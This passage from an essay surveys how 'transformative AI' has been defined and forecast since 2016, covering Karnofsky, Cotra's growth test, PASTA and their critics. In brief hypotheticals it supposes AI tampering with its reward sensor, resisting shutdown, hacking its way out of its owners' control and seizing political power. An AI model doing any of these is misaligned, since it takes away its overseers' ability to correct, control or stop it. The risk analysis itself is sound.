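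Davidson (2021) quantified this idea in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He assumed that there had been two transformative events and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. This gave him an upper limit of 1 in 130 a year for AGI in the early years of AI research. If that annual chance stayed constant, the chance over 20 years would be about 14%. Counting progress instead of years therefore accounts for almost all of the difference between a negligible chance and a substantial one.

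Counting progress seems more reasonable, since these transitions are caused by inventions rather than the passage of time. But Davidson called the evidence only somewhat informative, because very few past developments, and possibly none, had an impact comparable to AGI's. He combined it with other comparisons, such as how long ambitious scientific projects usually take, and with the fact that AI research had not yet produced AGI. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible. Karnofsky's category is broader than Davidson's AGI, which has to do virtually any cognitive task at human cost or less, so a somewhat higher figure of 10% looks reasonable for it even before considering the details of AI research.

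Economic growth rates have risen greatly over the past 10,000 years, but Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* found no sign that growth is still speeding up, and some sign that it is slowing down. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky said this made him especially sceptical of forecasts that transformative AI would arrive by 2036 or earlier. He still put the chance of that above 10%.

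### A broad term for a narrower danger

The breadth that helped the forecast made the definition less useful for discussing accidents. In the second post, Karnofsky acknowledged that a globally catastrophic accident "only makes sense for certain kinds of AI", and not for everything he would count as transformative. Such an accident would require an autonomous system that nobody was keeping in check. For example, a system trained to maximise a reward signal might learn to tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and then try to avoid being switched off. A program that helps the police search through video footage could transform a society without behaving this way.

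The 10% forecast therefore includes AI that could not cause such an accident. If, for illustration, half of that probability came from systems too narrow or too passive to cause one, the chance of AI that could would be 5%. Karnofsky did not say how he would divide the probability. The term fits misuse much better, because the danger of misuse comes from how powerful a technology is and who controls it, whatever the AI's own goals.

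Muehlhauser suggested a definition for people mainly worried about losing control of AI. They could ask when a machine would match, "at any cost", highly skilled people in a few chosen occupations, such as AI research, computer security, negotiation and intelligence analysis. This capability-based definition drops the condition that AI must be as cheap as a human worker. An AI too expensive to replace anybody in an office might still be good enough at hacking to escape its owners' control. Such an AI would not fit Karnofsky's labour description, and it could fit the other two only after it had already changed the world.

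## How the definition was misread, criticised and reworked after 2016

In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, dated 1 June 2019, Muehlhauser wrote that most people who came across Karnofsky's definition misunderstood it unless they already knew Open Philanthropy's work. He blamed this partly on talk of a "4th industrial revolution". Open Philanthropy meant a much bigger change than that phrase suggests. People who use it usually count electricity and mass production as the second industrial revolution and computers as the third, so a fourth would only need to be about as big as the arrival of computers.

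Muehlhauser answered with the six charts from his 2017 study, in which the change after the first industrial revolution is far larger than the changes after the second and third, or after the Scientific Revolution of the 17th century. The last result is slightly awkward because Karnofsky had used the Scientific Revolution to convey how much a narrow AI might speed up research. By Muehlhauser's measures, a speed-up of that size would count only once it changed how people lived. He left out the agricultural revolution because most of it happened before recorded history, so the charts explain only Karnofsky's comparison with the industrial revolution.

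Muehlhauser also loosened the forecast in a footnote. He wrote that Open Philanthropy did not necessarily expect the full impact within the next few decades, but saw a decent chance that developments in AI would more or less "lock in" such an impact by then. He compared this to 1810, when the eventual effects of the industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed, though most were still to come. On this reading, the forecast for 2036 could come true while the world still looked much the same, which makes it easier to fulfil than a forecast of the transition itself, but much harder to check.

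### Three levels of transformation

Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University and Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge agreed that an impact-based term was more useful than AGI or "human-level AI". But in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, first posted in December 2019, they complained that people who called AI transformative were often unclear about how much change they meant. They compared four definitions and found them all somewhat ambiguous. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, for example, had written of AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without explaining what counts as radical. Karnofsky's comparison was more specific, but they could not tell what would make a change "comparable" to the industrial revolution.

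They looked for an answer in economic history. What transformative technologies have in common, they argued, is that they cause "practically irreversible" change, which no group could undo however motivated and well resourced it was. Trying to get rid of electricity now, for instance, would probably kill a great many people. But a change can be hard to reverse without being very important. One of their own examples of technological lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which typists have used since the 1870s. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore added two further dimensions, how many areas of life a change affects and how extreme it is, and proposed three levels:

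- Narrowly transformative AI could irreversibly change one area of society, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- Transformative AI could irreversibly change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did.
- Radically transformative AI could do this too, and would also radically change the measures of human progress and well-being, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

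Karnofsky's transformative AI belongs at the top level of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scheme, but they use the term for the middle level. Anyone who adopts their scheme will therefore use "transformative AI" for AI comparable to electricity, which is close to the misreading Muehlhauser had tried to correct. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wanted a middle level because many researchers thought the top level was centuries away or impossible, but would be willing to discuss a less extreme category.

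All three levels concern the *potential* for change, because nobody can be certain in advance what a type of AI will do to society, so people can classify a system before its effects arrive. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that existing AI surveillance might already have the potential to change the power of states irreversibly, though whether it did so would depend more on politics than on technology. The technology would qualify under Karnofsky's rough definition only if that change happened, whereas it qualifies under theirs either way. But their definition requires people to agree on what the technology could do, which may be just as hard.

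They also found no clear case of a single technology causing a change at the top level. The agricultural and industrial revolutions seem to have come from clusters of technologies interacting with other features of society. They suggested that AI might be an exception because it is a method that produces many technologies. They did not say how large a change in human well-being would have to be to count as radical.

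### Cotra's growth test

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave the definition a numerical threshold in a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. She estimated that the world economy grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold increase. By analogy, she defined transformative AI as software that would make the economy grow ten times as fast as it does now if people used it everywhere it was profitable.

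An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. At 30% a year, it doubles in less than three. After a decade, the first economy is about a third larger and the second is nearly 14 times as large. This tenfold increase in the growth rate is still much smaller than those in Hanson's growth modes, in which each revolution eventually sped up growth more than a hundredfold. Cotra compared growth before the industrial revolution with growth while industry was still spreading, whereas Hanson estimated the rate of a fully industrial economy. So people who agree to measure "comparable" by growth can still arrive at very different thresholds.

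Cotra's version depends partly on what AI could do, because of its condition about profitable use, so like the labour description, it could cover AI that governments had banned. Her colleagues sometimes left out this condition. In its report on explosive growth, Coefficient Giving described her version as AI that "drives" world output to grow by about 20–30% a year, which suggests that the growth has to happen.

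In a May 2021 interview, the podcast host Daniel Filan asked Cotra whether it was a problem that the definition left open what the program would look like or do. She agreed that it wasn't concrete. It was meant to point to what Open Philanthropy cared about without arguing over whether a machine could have feelings or would be a single program. For the forecast, she used a more specific target, a single trained model that would transform the economy if copies of it worked everywhere, and estimated when developers could afford the computation to train one. To judge how capable the model had to be, she imagined a "virtual human" that could do a remote worker's job about as well, cheaply and quickly as a person. She thought that level of ability would be enough, and perhaps slightly more than necessary.

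The forecast therefore depended much more on comparisons with the human brain than on the growth figure. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), a summary of the report, says in a footnote that Cotra would probably have used the same comparisons with a somewhat different definition. Her estimates of the computation needed spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, so replacing a tenfold speed-up with a fivefold one would hardly have changed her estimate of a roughly 47% chance of transformative AI by 2050. The impact-based definition explained why the date mattered, but to estimate that date, Cotra needed an idea of the machine's abilities.

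Being able to afford the computation may not be enough to produce transformative AI, either. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that when participants in a forecasting tournament supplied their own figures for Cotra's model, it produced earlier dates for transformative AI than their overall forecasts did. The participants presumably expected other obstacles or doubted the model.

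### Could the decisive change come before the growth?

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, objected that growth might come too late to be a useful sign. People worried about AI risk mostly want to know when they will lose the ability to reduce it, which Kokotajlo called the "point of no return". AI can speed up the whole economy only after it becomes cheaper than human workers and companies design new products and build factories. One very capable system might be enough to seize political power, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Governments in a cold war might also keep their best AI secret, so it could affect the balance of power long before it affected output.

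Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the world's oceans, but the world economy was still growing at about its old pace. Growth did not pick up much until around 1850, long after the decisive change had come for many of the conquered peoples.

Kokotajlo did not claim that AI would follow this pattern, and thought the point of no return could also coincide with faster growth or come years after it. The objection is still good, because it requires only that the two dates could be far apart. It is weaker against Karnofsky's definition than against Cotra's, because a permanent AI takeover would be a transition on any reasonable reading of the rough definition, whatever happened to output. But a funder who waited for the transition itself would also be too late, since the chance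 to prevent a takeover might disappear before anyone noticed a change.

Cotra had anticipated part of the problem. Her report has a footnote, which Karnofsky later cited in her defence, about AI that could be transformative without affecting economic growth in the way she described. The growth figure is therefore best treated as an illustration of how large the change would be. Using it as a strict test would leave out some of the cases that worried Open Philanthropy most.

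### PASTA and the 2021 restatement

In a series of blog posts in 2021, Karnofsky redefined transformative AI as AI that could carry the world into a "qualitatively different future". He named the industrial revolution as the latest change of this kind, and added the emergence of humans to the earlier ones. This wording is easier to understand than the 2016 version but vaguer, because the agricultural and industrial revolutions are now examples rather than part of the definition.

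He made up for this by concentrating on one kind of AI, PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"), which can automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It could be one system or many specialised ones, with some designing experiments, for example, and others checking papers for errors. Karnofsky hoped the new term would remove "unnecessary baggage" from the debate about AGI, since AI might be able to do all of this without being able to do everything a person can.

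PASTA resembles the science description from 2016, but AI could qualify as PASTA without setting off a transition. AI research is also central to Karnofsky's argument about PASTA. He thought the supply of human minds limits innovation today. If AI could do all research, including research into making more and better AI, new ideas would lead to more researchers, who would produce more ideas.

With PASTA, Karnofsky returned to a definition based on capabilities, though he chose them for their likely impact. This gave him something more definite to forecast, and he put the chance of AI close enough to PASTA to count as transformative at about 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. But the link to a transition is now a prediction instead of part of the definition, so a critic can accept that PASTA is coming and still doubt that it will transform the world.

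### Did computers already qualify?

One reader of the series criticised both Karnofsky's new wording and the older definitions in a long public comment. The reader thought that the new wording was far too vague for anyone to judge a forecast by, and that the comparison with the industrial revolution was not much better. The world economy grew almost threefold between 1760 and 1840, and roughly 30-fold between 1940 and 2020, which the reader called the age of the computer. During the later period, the Soviet Union fell, China rose, and countries founded the United Nations and the European Union. The reader asked why existing software hadn't already brought about a comparable transition.

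The reader also asked how anyone could attribute growth to one technology. The economy could not have grown as much without software, but many other things contributed. If growth sped up tenfold while software's share of the economy stayed the same, it would be unclear whether software had caused the increase. A growth test would also miss slow, lasting change. The economy might grow by only 1% a year for 150 years, to about four and a half times its size, while AI permanently changed who held power and what they valued.

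Karnofsky largely conceded the point about vagueness. He agreed that he could not simply hand the term to professional forecasters, but thought it pointed to something important and had not seen a better way to do so. He preferred Cotra's more detailed version, and thought most people could get a good idea of what she meant. The reader was not persuaded, and asked why anyone would publish the odds of transformative AI arriving by a particular year if the term was too vague to settle whether the forecast was right.

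The claim about computers has a better answer than the one Karnofsky gave. "Transition" can mean a change in the path the world is on, rather than a lot of growth along the same path. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who described the industrial revolution as a "phase transition" after which "the old parameters no longer hold". In Muehlhauser's figures, output per head barely rose for millennia, then grew by about 1.6% a year between 1850 and 1900 and 2.3% a year during the 20th century. The rise to 1.6% was a change of path, and the rise to 2.3% was a moderate acceleration along that new path.

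The reader's numbers support this answer. The world economy more than tripled between 1940 and 1965, when few people had ever used a computer, and grew no faster over the next 55 years as computers spread. Computers might have prevented a slowdown, in which case their effect was larger than the growth rate suggests. But both of Karnofsky's examples are changes that started a trend rather than sustained one.

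This reading does not settle how much of a transition must be credited to AI, but that problem is less serious than it looks. The steam engine was not the only cause of the industrial revolution, so it would be unreasonable to require AI to be the only cause of a transition. The point about slow change counts against Cotra's growth test but not against the rough definition, which allows for transitions as slow as the spread of farming.

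The reader's doubts about PASTA are harder to answer. Scientists have long handed work to machines, and the reader thought science might go from 90% to 99% automated over several years with growth no faster than usual. Karnofsky replied that, at some degree of automation, science would progress dramatically faster than ever before. He admitted that this was neither self-evident nor proved in his series.

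### How people use the term now

Economists who adopted the term have tended to define the impact in ways they can model. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) considered both AI that greatly speeds up growth and misaligned AI that could wipe out humanity. They argued that financial markets should react to either one, because people who expect to be much richer soon, or dead, have less reason to save. Their approach again covers extinction, which a test based on growth alone leaves out.

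The economist Anton Korinek raised a more basic problem in *Comments on GWP Growth*, his review of the funder's report on explosive growth. His first reaction was to ask "growth in what?" Economists designed gross domestic product around human beings. If AI systems produced mostly for other AI systems, output might rise sharply on some measures while people's lives hardly improved. Muehlhauser's charts would help show whether this was happening, since they include life expectancy and extreme poverty as well as income.

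Karnofsky's original wording is still used. *Transformative AI*, an entry in the wiki of the online community LessWrong, opens with the rough definition and contrasts it with terms that refer to an AI's abilities. Convergence Analysis' *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* calls the term both "widely used and well-defined". The claim that it is well-defined is harder to defend. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, looked at the literature for *Beyond the AI Hype* and found that people used "transformative" for everything from a modest reorganisation of industries to a change on the scale of the agricultural revolution. Muehlhauser had made much the same complaint in 2019.

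Coefficient Giving has kept the term and made it more prominent, and now has a fund called Navigating Transformative AI. Its website still carries Muehlhauser's note, with a warning that some of the content may be outdated. George Rosenfeld, who helps run the organisation's work in this area, explained the idea to friends and family in *A personal letter on transformative AI* (2026). He asked them to imagine a historical transformation that took five centuries happening in five years, and wrote that AI had not transformed the world as of March 2026. The comparison with history is familiar, but the emphasis on speed is new. Neither of Karnofsky's 2016 definitions requires a fast transition, while much of Rosenfeld's concern is that people would have no time to adapt.

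A funder can work with a loose term because it only has to decide which problems deserve money, but legislators would find one much harder to use. If a law banned transformative AI under the rough definition, a court could not establish that a company had broken it until the transition was under way, when a ban would be of little use. Banning AI with the *potential* to cause a transition would allow earlier action, but a company would have to predict its next model's effects on society to know whether the model was legal. A limit on computing power or on specific dangerous abilities would be easier to enforce, though it would cover some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones.
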